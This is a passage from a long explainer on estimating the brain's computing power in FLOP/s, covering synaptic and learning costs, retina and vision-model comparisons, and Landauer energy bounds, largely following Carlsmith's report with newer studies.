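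- Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi model each synapse as several variables that change at different speeds, which helps a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. This might multiply the cost by anything from 2 to 30.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, the same range he uses for the spike's immediate effect, and thinks the true figure may be lower. Several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to that range. Lennie's estimate that more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling gives it some support. If computation tracked energy use, learning would less than double the total. But simulating a cell's chemistry can require a great deal of arithmetic even when the chemistry itself uses very little energy.

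Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so an estimate based on them would be much higher.

### Neuromodulators, glia and electrical synapses

Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate whole groups of neurons, and they can change how a circuit responds to the same input. They clearly affect what the brain does, but modeling them may not take much computation. Many of them spread slowly through a region, so a program could store one value for many cells and update it occasionally. Some neurons also release them rarely. In one well-studied case, a nerve ending may fire about 400 times for every packet of neuropeptide it releases.

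Glia are about as numerous as neurons. Astrocytes, the star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, seem to do some processing of their own. In zebrafish, they detect when the animal's efforts are having no effect and help trigger a change in behaviour. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the total would roughly double, a small change on this scale. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which also suggests a minor role. But cell counts could be misleading, because a single human astrocyte may contact about two million synapses.

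Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell to another, are harder to dismiss. They pass signals continuously, and Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, suggested modelling them as connections that update at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, one electrical synapse would require as much computation as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. The computation for electrical synapses would be negligible only if chemical synapses outnumbered them by well over 1,000 to 1. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor, which is weaker support than a count would be.

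### Why the range could be too low

Spikes at synapses, firing, and learning each have an upper figure of 1e17 FLOP/s. Their sum is 3e17, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e17 because the inputs don't justify more precision. The match between the three figures is not independent confirmation, because he started from a default of one FLOP per spike and observed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover many of the complications. Older estimates by other people aren't independent either, since most of them multiply a synapse count by a firing rate and would share any error in that approach.

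The assumption that affects the estimate most is that operations are sparse, meaning that synapses need computation only when spikes arrive. A dense simulation of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, at one FLOP each per millisecond, would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and more elaborate synapses would need more. Most of this work is unnecessary for a synapse with a fixed weight. At least one large brain simulation has updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

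The case for updating every synapse is stronger if chemical processes inside synapses continue between spikes. If a quantity simply decays, the program can wait until the next spike and then calculate the accumulated decay. This shortcut fails if many quantities keep influencing one another in the meantime.

Some neurons might need still shorter steps. Cells in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If the whole brain needed that resolution, the range of 1e17 to 1e18 would rise a hundredfold, but it may be that only a few specialised circuits need it. A higher firing rate would matter less. An average of 10 spikes a second would raise the top of Carlsmith's range tenfold, and it would be possible only if Lennie's energy calculation were wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

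Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, use a different method to reach an estimate of 6.24e18 FLOP/s. They simulated small clusters of neurons, which they call neural spheres, and found that some settle into long repeating patterns of activity while others fire irregularly. They propose that the brain stores memories in the repeating patterns and processes information with the irregular ones. Their estimate is derived from this theory. Their most exhaustive simulations used only five neurons, so applying the theory to a whole brain is a very large extrapolation. They also argue that the figure is reasonable because it falls within the physical limits on energy use, but this shows at most that such a brain is possible. The estimate deserves little weight until someone tests the theory on real neural tissue.

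The many ways the range could be too low are not independent. If synapses perform complicated computations that no one can simplify, dendrites probably do too, and if simple models are adequate for one, they are probably adequate for the other. The range is therefore less likely to be too low than it would be if these possibilities were independent, but if it is too low, it is more likely to be far too low.

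### Why the range could be too high

All of these estimates count the computation of each neuron separately, which may repeat the mistake of estimating the V100 chip's computing power from its transistors. Single neurons are noisy, and the brain may use a large group of them to represent something that a computer could store as one reliable number. Recordings provide some evidence of this. According to Wärnberg and Kumar, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers would describe most of what the network is doing at a given moment. If that were true throughout the brain, a model could track at least a hundred times fewer quantities than there are neurons.

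The saving in FLOP/s could be smaller if the rules for changing those ten numbers are complicated. Experimenters also tend to give animals very simple tasks, which may use only a fraction of what a network can do. Carlsmith put this subject at the top of his list for further work.

Many synapses may also contribute very little. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of the excitatory synapses on a neuron have a nearly negligible effect on the voltage at its cell body. If a model could ignore them, the effective number of synapses would fall by a factor of ten. But he suggests that the weak synapses may be a reserve that the neuron can strengthen during learning. In that case, a model would still have to store them and would need a way to select which ones to strengthen.

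The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't share. It had to fit inside a skull, run on very little power, and use slow, unreliable parts that evolution couldn't redesign from scratch. Moravec pointed out that the human genome, at about 1e10 bits, is much too small to specify 1e14 synapses one by one. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only to cope with these limits, and a computer could do without it. But De Schutter argues that evolution works by adding complexity. It may have used chemical processes that use few of a cell's resources but take a great deal of computation to simulate.

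Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more persuasive overall than the reasons for higher ones. The reasons for lower figures justify more confidence in the lower part of his range, or in figures below it. They don't provide a new lower end, because nobody has measured how far redundancy, weak synapses or evolutionary constraints would reduce the computing power needed.

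## Estimating from comparisons with artificial vision

A vision comparison avoids having to decide how much of a neuron's internal activity matters. Instead, the forecaster scales up the cost of an artificial system that does the same job as some part of the brain:

> brain compute = cost of the artificial system × allowance for what it can't do ÷ that part's share of the brain

Forecasters have mostly based these comparisons on two parts of the visual system. The retina, at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue, but it may be unlike the rest of the brain. The visual cortex is more typical, but nobody knows how much of its function artificial vision systems reproduce.

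### Moravec's retina

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass their signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect either. He allowed ten detections a second, because people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that:

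> 1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to have 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives his figure of 1e14. In the 1980s he had used the same retina figure but scaled it by the number of neurons, and got 1e13. He later explained that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

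Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. He doubted that this could simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it is closer to the minimum compute needed to do the brain's tasks than to the compute needed to model each neuron.

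The calculation leaves out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to changes in light, anticipating the path of a moving object, and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Ten detections a second may also be too few, since people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

### Networks that predict the retina's output

Later researchers trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Carlsmith bases estimates on two of them.

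In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. The retina's reliability, which limits how well any model can do, was 0.8. In 2017 Batty and colleagues used a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, to predict the responses of primate ganglion cells. It captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a cell's responses that the stimulus accounts for.

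The convolutional network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for processing the image, so predicting more cells adds little. The cost per cell therefore depends on how many cells share the network:

- With about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, each cell costs 2e9 FLOP/s.
- With 676 cells, the size of the network's last layer, each costs 3e7.
- With 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input, each costs about 1e7.

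Carlsmith uses the last figure, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. The first would give 2e15 FLOP/s, and he says he is unsure which number of cells is right.

For the recurrent network, he estimates 1e5 FLOPs per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. He is unsure how this computation would be divided among cells, so he counts the full amount for each cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for a million cells.

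These estimates are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The networks predict the retina's spikes, whereas Moravec's programs only detect edges and motion. Reproducing spikes may take far more computation than performing the task they serve, just as imitating a single neuron may take more than the neuron's own task requires. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec left out raised the computation required by four or five orders of magnitude. He also notes that networks that recognise objects in much larger colour images use about as many FLOP/s as the convolutional network.

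The network's design accounts for some of its computation. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) describes a 2023 version that takes in 40 frames at once and makes a new prediction every 10 milliseconds. Each prediction therefore reprocesses 39 frames that the network has already seen. A design that kept a memory of earlier frames might avoid much of this work.

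However, neither network does everything a retina does. Both take small black-and-white inputs and were trained on a narrow range of scenes. They don't adapt to changes in light, and they may miss correlations between the responses of different cells. A network without these limitations might need more computation, although Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Open Philanthropy that a simple model can capture adaptation to light.

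### From the retina to the whole brain

The scaling factor depends on what the forecaster compares. These are Carlsmith's figures, with mass and volume combined because they give the same range.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the convolutional network's 1e13 | From the recurrent network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
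| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The estimates range from 1e12 to 1e20. Five of those eight orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about how much computation it takes to do the retina's work, and three come from uncertainty about how to scale that figure up to the whole brain.

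Part of the disagreement about scaling is over simple measurements. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar took it to weigh 0.4 grams. The neuron count depends on whether it includes the retina's roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells. The synapse row uses Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith couldn't tell where that number came from.

Better measurements wouldn't settle which quantity scales with computation. Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ in structure and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. The mechanism estimate assigns operations to each spike at a synapse, which is a reason to scale by synapses. But doing so reintroduces an assumption that the vision comparison was supposed to avoid and makes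 the two lines of evidence less independent.

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, whichever quantity is used. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while circuits in the cortex have more connections and more loops. The retina also seems to change less with experience, so an estimate based on it may leave out most of the computation needed for learning. Moravec, however, argued that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, so scaling up from it would give too high a figure. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up.

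Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, points out that the retina is hardly a simple circuit, since it has over 100 types of cell and uses most of the known neurotransmitters. He also argues that a few variables could not summarise its activity, because its million outputs report different things. He suspects that the same is true elsewhere in the brain, which would limit how much replacing large groups of neurons with a few numbers could reduce the computation needed.

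### What newer retina models change

Meister's "standard model" is much simpler than the networks Carlsmith used. Each bipolar cell, one of the intermediate cells, takes a weighted sum of the light over a small area and a short period. The connection to the ganglion cell passes on the result only if it is above a threshold. The ganglion cell then takes a weighted sum of these outputs. Meister argues that this model, with different settings and sometimes added inhibition, accounts for most of what the roughly 40 types of ganglion cell do, including motion anticipation. The model treats nearly every cell as a single point, even though some retinal cells process signals separately in different branches.

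To estimate the computation this scheme requires, suppose that each ganglion cell pools 100 bipolar cells, and that each bipolar cell needs 40 FLOPs to weight 20 light inputs, 20 to filter the result over time and apply the threshold, and 2 to add its output to the ganglion cell's total. At 100 updates a second, a ganglion cell needs 100 × 62 × 100, or 6.2e5 FLOP/s, and a million of them need about 6e11 FLOP/s. This is about 600 times Moravec's figure and a sixteenth of the convolutional network's. The inputs are illustrative. Including inhibition would raise the estimate, and sharing bipolar cells between ganglion cells would lower it.

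Experiments on primates also give some support to models that need little computation. For *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) recorded from the retinas of marmosets. At each moment, their model calculates the average brightness in the patch of the image that a cell responds to and how much the brightness varies within that patch. Once the researchers had measured the patch and the cell's response over time, they had only four parameters left to fit. For natural movies, adding the variation in brightness improved the correlation with recorded responses by 5 or 6% in two common types of cell and by 32% in a group of large cells, but made no difference in a fourth type. The model also did better than a more detailed one on flickering checkerboards, but that was partly because the researchers had too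 little data to fit the detailed model well.

In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained their main model on natural movies rather than retinal recordings. The model, a network with a single layer of simple spiking units, learned to predict what a movie would show about an eighth of a second later. Its units came to resemble the main types of primate ganglion cell, and some showed motion anticipation. It also predicted recorded responses from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders better than the same network did when trained to encode the present frame. It did so without the threshold between bipolar and ganglion cells that is central to Meister's model, so the retina's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on one elaborate design.

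However, simple models don't give the most accurate predictions. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), capturing responses to moving natural scenes seems to take at least three layers, and deep networks have been the most successful models so far. When Dobek and colleagues rebuilt the convolutional network, its correlation with the recordings was 0.57 to 0.59. They call this very close to the results published in 2023, so it may not measure the same thing as the 2019 figure of more than 0.7. They also tried networks with five to eight times fewer parameters. These predicted the size of the responses more accurately but their timing less accurately, and their correlations fell to between 0.47 and 0.57. Fewer parameters needn't mean proportionally fewer operations, because a convolutional network applies each filter at many places in the image. The smaller networks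 also process the same 40 frames.

Large networks may need less computation per cell than small experiments suggest. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a network in which a shared core extracts features from a movie and a small separate readout predicts the activity of each recorded nerve ending. Its developers evaluated it on 17,272 units. When so many outputs share a core, the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the image. This supports dividing the computation among thousands of cells, as Carlsmith did, rather than attributing all of it to one cell.

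The newer work makes retina estimates of 1e14 FLOP/s or more look less likely, along with the highest whole-brain estimates in the table. It doesn't narrow the range of three orders of magnitude that comes from scaling. No one has shown that a simple model preserves everything the rest of the brain needs from the eye.

### Pricing the visual cortex from an image classifier

The other comparison uses image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories, rather than models that predict spikes. Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, whose top five guesses include the right category about 95% of the time. A person who took a similar test scored 94.9%. The network uses 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s.

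There is some reason to compare such networks with the visual cortex. Their early layers contain detectors for lines and edges, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers have also predicted about half the explainable variance in the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys using networks trained only to classify images.

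To get from 1e10 FLOP/s to the whole brain, Carlsmith needs the share of the brain's capacity that classifying images takes up, and the factor by which the network falls short of human ability. He tries three combinations:

| Estimate | Part of the cortex used for classification | Share of the whole brain | Allowance for human ability | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
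| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

In the low row, for example, 1e10 FLOP/s times 10 is 1e11, and dividing by 1% gives 1e13.

The network's computing requirements and accuracy have been measured, and the recognition speed has fairly wide support. The other inputs are much weaker. A 1995 estimate puts V1 at about 3e8 neurons, but counts in chimpanzees suggest that this could be ten times too low. Carlsmith calls his range for the whole visual cortex, 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, a ballpark figure. The percentages devoted to classification are guesses.

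The allowances for human ability are partly guesses too. The factor of 10 roughly reflects input size, since the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The factor of 100 is the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger classifier that handles unfamiliar photographs better. Earlier classifiers had performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a set of pictures chosen to remove helpful biases such as typical backgrounds. BiT-L reached 80% top-five accuracy on it. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000, which allows for further improvements.

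Even 1,000 could be too low. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, including particular mugs and chairs. Classification may also need unusually little computation for a visual task. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in an image, uses 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from EfficientDet-D7 would raise the estimates, but it performs more of the work of vision, so the forecaster should also assign it a larger share of the cortex. The calculation could also be too high because it counts dense operations, including multiplications by zero. A maker of sparse hardware puts the waste at 50 to 98%.

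### Whether a share of the cortex means anything

The guesses might matter less if each had a true value that researchers could eventually measure, but the share of the cortex used for classification may not have one. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by asking, in a question adapted from Nick Beckstead, what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "at least a millionth" is a bad answer, because there is no true fraction. A horse and a wheelbarrow both move loads, but no part of the horse's legs does the wheelbarrow's job.

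The calculation would make more sense if the brain gave each task its own patch of tissue, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted think it doesn't. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to the same picture changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. Unlike an ordinary classifier, V1 can also fill in the missing parts of an interrupted motion, and its neurons keep learning. The evidence from mice may not apply fully to people. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) notes that signals about behaviour don't appear to be present in primate V1.

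A forecaster could instead define the share as the fraction of spikes or signalling energy that the task accounts for. Carlsmith tries this using recordings from monkeys. In about half of the V1 neurons, the picture explained on average 28% of the variation in firing, and networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three gives 7% of V1. Using this instead of the 1% in his high estimate would divide the result by about seven. But the 7% measures how well a network predicts the neurons' activity, which may be a poor guide to how much of their computation the network does.

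Brain activity can also be a misleading guide to how much computation a task requires. Multiplying two large numbers mentally takes many spikes, but a computer can do it in a single FLOP. Object recognition is a fairer test because natural selection would have favoured brains that do it efficiently.

Carlsmith draws only a weak conclusion from the calculation, which suggests to him that the top of the mechanism range isn't far too low. To get an estimate well above 1e17 FLOP/s, a forecaster must assume that the classifier uses about a thousandth of the FLOPs needed to do what 1% of V1 does.

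### Whether newer vision models would move the estimate

Du and colleagues recorded from more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 while showing the animals tens of thousands of natural images. They then removed layers from a network that predicted the responses to see how many it needed. A four-layer network explained 73% of the explainable variance in the neurons that responded reliably, and a two-layer network explained 71%. For 166 monkey neurons, a two-layer network explained 56%, compared with 50% for an earlier five-layer model.

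The researchers made the network even smaller by giving each neuron its own "minimodel". These models share a first layer of 16 filters, and the second layer needs on average only 32 filters for a mouse neuron and 7 for a monkey neuron, with no loss of accuracy. But different neurons need different filters, so a single network for all the neurons worked well only with a wide second layer, and the researchers used 320 filters. The minimodels show that each neuron's response is fairly simple, but modelling all of V1 this way might still take a lot of computation.

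These results are evidence against the idea that predicting V1 takes very deep networks. They don't directly change the table, because the table starts from a network that classifies images. They also concern only responses to still pictures, and nearly half the explainable variance in the monkey neurons remains unexplained.

Replacing EfficientNet-B2, which dates from 2019, with a newer classifier would probably change the estimate less than the guesses do. A classifier that did the same job with a tenth of the FLOPs would lower each result by one order of magnitude, while the table spans more than four. A better classifier that used more FLOPs per image would need a smaller allowance for human ability, so the two changes would partly cancel out. A system that matched people on ordinary scenes with a known number of FLOPs would help most, because the forecaster could then replace a guessed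 allowance with a measured one. The share of the cortex would still be a guess, and an even harder one for current multimodal language models, which do much more than process images.

### Speech and translation

Drexler applied the same method to language in 2019. He estimated that Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, needed about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech in real time, and he assigned the task more than 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assigned translation 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s. Both results are consistent with his overall figure of less than 1e15 FLOP/s.

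Both estimates also depend on assumed shares of the brain, which Carlsmith didn't check. People listening or translating normally also understand the words, and it is hard to separate the brain activity that produces the transcript or translation from the activity that produces the understanding. If transcription used only 0.001% of the brain, Drexler's first estimate would rise from 1e12 to 1e14.

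## Setting an upper bound from the brain's energy use

The energy bound starts from the brain's power use and temperature, which physiologists have measured fairly well, so it doesn't require judgements about which biology matters. Given these two quantities, physics limits how many bits the brain can erase each second. Turning this limit into a ceiling on brain compute requires a further assumption that doesn't follow from physics.

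Other physical limits are too loose to be useful. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, and at that limit its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith therefore focuses on the energy needed to erase information.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum cost in energy:

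> minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Physicists often measure very small energies in multiples of kT, and the minimum in those units is about 0.69 kT.

The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy can't decrease. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the computer has to release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

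A computer can erase information without anyone intending it to. For example, a circuit might output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so some information about the inputs is lost unless the computer has kept it elsewhere.

Physicists have argued over the details, but most accept the principle, and several recent experiments appear to confirm it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert gives a more general version, in which the minimum energy is kT multiplied by the drop in entropy. Resetting a bit that was almost certainly 0 already therefore takes less energy than resetting one that was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Applying the principle to a brain is harder, and Wolpert thought that a rigorous calculation would be a large research project.

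### The brain's power budget

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). Most estimates put its power use between 10 and 20 watts. Its temperature is about 310 kelvin. The bound uses this temperature even if the room is cold, because the brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, which are about as warm as it is.

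At 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is about 3e-21 joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives a limit of about 7e21 erasures per second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6e22 because it uses a minimum of 1.3e-21 joules at body temperature, which is too low by a factor of a little over two.

The brain can't devote all 20 watts to computation. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates that the cortex uses 38% of its energy to maintain the resting voltages of neurons and glia, and only 13% to restore the ions that spikes displace. Nearly all the rest supports processes unrelated to signalling, such as transporting materials inside cells. Counting only the 13% would lower the upper bound by slightly less than a factor of ten. Carlsmith uses the full 20 watts because he wants the bound to be safely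 high.

### From erasures to operations

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one of the same length. Unless the computer saves an input, an operation on 8-bit numbers starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8. Actual circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient digital multiplier they examined erases 8 × n² bits when it multiplies two n-bit numbers, or 512 for 8-bit numbers. Dividing 7e21 by the number of bits erased per operation gives a different ceiling for each assumption:

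| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure per operation | 1 | 7e21 |
| 8-bit operation, counting only the lost input | 8 | about 1e21 |
| 16-bit operation, counting only the lost input | 16 | 4e20 |
| 8-bit multiplication, present digital design | 512 | about 1e19 |
| 16-bit multiplication, present digital design | 2,048 | 3e18 |

The last two rows describe how engineers build multipliers, but a brain may work differently. Sarpeshkar estimates that a digital 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, while an analog circuit, which represents numbers as electric currents, needs only four to eight. Carlsmith gives the digital figures little weight for this reason.

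The choice of word length can also make a brain look close to the physical limit. Ma and Guo calculate that their estimate of 6.24e18 FLOP/s would take at least 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts they allow for the brain's computing and communication. But this assumes that each operation erases 128 bits. At 8 bits per operation, the minimum would be 0.15 watts, far below the 3 watts available.

### The missing premise

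The table gives the number of operations that an ideal computer could perform using as much power as the brain, if it erased bits in the ways listed. Such a computer might still not be able to do everything a brain does, because the brain may not be performing FLOPs at all.

Carlsmith extends his comparison with an old bridge to explain the gap. Suppose every brick in a new bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it. If it is made of steel, the builder can learn very little from the amount of mortar. In the same way, a limit on the brain's bit erasures limits the FLOP/s needed to replace it only if the brain erases at least about one bit for each FLOP in the replacement.

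That condition can fail in principle. Multiplying two prime numbers gives a product that no other pair of primes gives, so the primes can be recovered from the product without erasing anything. Yet recovering them can take an enormous number of FLOPs. A valid ceiling of 7e21 therefore needs two claims about the brain:

- On average, the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit.
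- On average, one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

### Whether useful computation has to erase bits

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted defended the first claim by pointing to general features of information processing. The physicist Jess Riedel gave the example of someone dodging a rock. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce the information they carry to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all of it. Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because there isn't much one can do with a single bit before erasing it. Neurons also routinely reset the voltage across their membranes. If that voltage carries information the brain uses, each reset erases some of it.

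However, a computer can perform any calculation without erasing bits along the way. It keeps enough information at each step to reconstruct the previous one. After copying out the answer, it runs the steps backwards to clear the intermediate results. This apparently increases the time and memory needed by only a modest factor. Programmers rarely do this because erasing a bit uses very little energy compared with what a chip wastes in other ways. Christiano pointed out that brains, by contrast, could have depended on reversible operations from the beginning if early nervous systems had access to useful ones.

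Sandberg estimates how many bits the brain actually erases using work by Monteforte and Wolf, who measured how quickly a network of simple model neurons loses information about its earlier states. They found a loss of roughly one bit per neuron per spike. With 1e11 neurons firing once a second, that comes to 1e11 bits per second, eleven orders of magnitude below the limit.

This weakens the argument from erasures, even though it first looks like support for a low ceiling. If the brain erases only 1e11 bits per second and replacing it takes even 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanism range, then the replacement needs 100 FLOPs for every bit erased. The first claim would then be false, unless far fewer than 1e13 FLOP/s are enough. Sandberg's figure comes from a very simple kind of model neuron, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it does show how poorly anyone knows how many bits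 a brain erases.

### How much energy the brain's parts use

The stronger argument replaces the first claim, about erasures, with the claim that the brain's smallest useful operation releases at least 0.69 kT as heat, whether or not it erases anything. If one FLOP can stand in for each such operation, the upper bound is again 7e21 FLOP/s.

Known signalling processes in the brain use far more than 0.69 kT. Cells carry energy in ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT when a cell breaks it down. Lennie estimates that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4e9 of these molecules, or about 6e10 kT. Just over half of that energy goes to the responses the spike produces at other neurons' synapses, and a third goes to sending the spike along the axon. Sending a single bit through a chemical synapse takes about 1e5 kT, according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024).

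At the Landauer minimum, the energy of one spike would be enough for about 9e10 erasures. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (2020) puts the maximum at 3.4e11 bits and therefore questions the usual assumption that a spike carries at most one bit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) starts from a lower energy per spike and gets 7.8e9. It also calculates that the cortex could perform 1.2e21 elementary operations per second if all its spiking energy were used at the limit. These calculations give upper limits and are not evidence that neurons come anywhere close to them. Wolpert thought that a neuron uses very complicated machinery, far from the limits of efficiency, to pass on a single bit.

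Riedel makes a similar point about the whole brain in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). He expects it to do much less computation than the Landauer ceiling allows, partly because most of its heat-producing processes, such as cell maintenance, have nothing to do with computing.

Once the argument depends on how the brain actually uses energy, the energy of an ATP molecule is as reasonable a unit as 0.69 kT. Lennie's figures for the cortex imply that the whole brain uses about 1.3e20 ATP molecules a second, and Carlsmith takes 2e20 as a rough maximum. At one molecule per FLOP, the upper bound would be between 1e20 and 2e20 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would bring the bound below 2e19 FLOP/s. No physical law requires this minimum of ten, which is a judgement about how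 well evolution uses energy.

Some biological processes come much closer to the limit. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes calculations in which cells use about 3.17e-19 joules to add each amino acid to a protein, about 26 times the theoretical minimum of 1.24e-20 joules. If neurons compute with molecular processes this efficient, the energy of a spike is a poor guide to the energy their operations use.

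### Reversible computing and current chips

Engineers who work on reversible computing try to build machines that use less than 0.69 kT per operation. They need algorithms that avoid erasing bits, and hardware that carries out each step with almost no friction, electrical resistance or other waste. Saving energy generally means running more slowly. A reversible computer also has to work with whatever state a component is already in, whereas an ordinary computer can spend energy to force the component into a known state. Michael Frank, a specialist in the field, has said that the necessary engineering would be far more advanced than that of today's best devices.

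The brain is unlikely to contain such hardware. Its parts are large and warm. Neurons amplify their signals to overcome noise, which produces heat, and they rely on chemicals that spread by diffusion, which increases entropy. Frank saw no evidence of anything like reversible computing in biology, but he thought some nearly reversible processes in the brain might play a part in computation, and nobody knows enough to rule this out.

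The best artificial hardware is still far from the limit. The V100 uses 300 watts to perform 1e14 FLOP/s, or about a billion times 0.69 kT per FLOP at room temperature. Nvidia rates its B200, a data-centre chip in wide use in 2025, at about 2.2e15 16-bit FLOP/s and 1,000 watts. That is about 1.5e8 times 0.69 kT per FLOP, roughly a sevenfold improvement. At the B200's efficiency, the brain's 20 watts would provide only about 5e13 FLOP/s. For the brain's tasks to require 7e21 FLOP/s, the brain would have to get over a hundred million times as much useful work from each joule as the B200 does.

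Chips use much of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, which is about 64,000 times as much. The arithmetic is also inefficient, since the addition uses about 7 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit.

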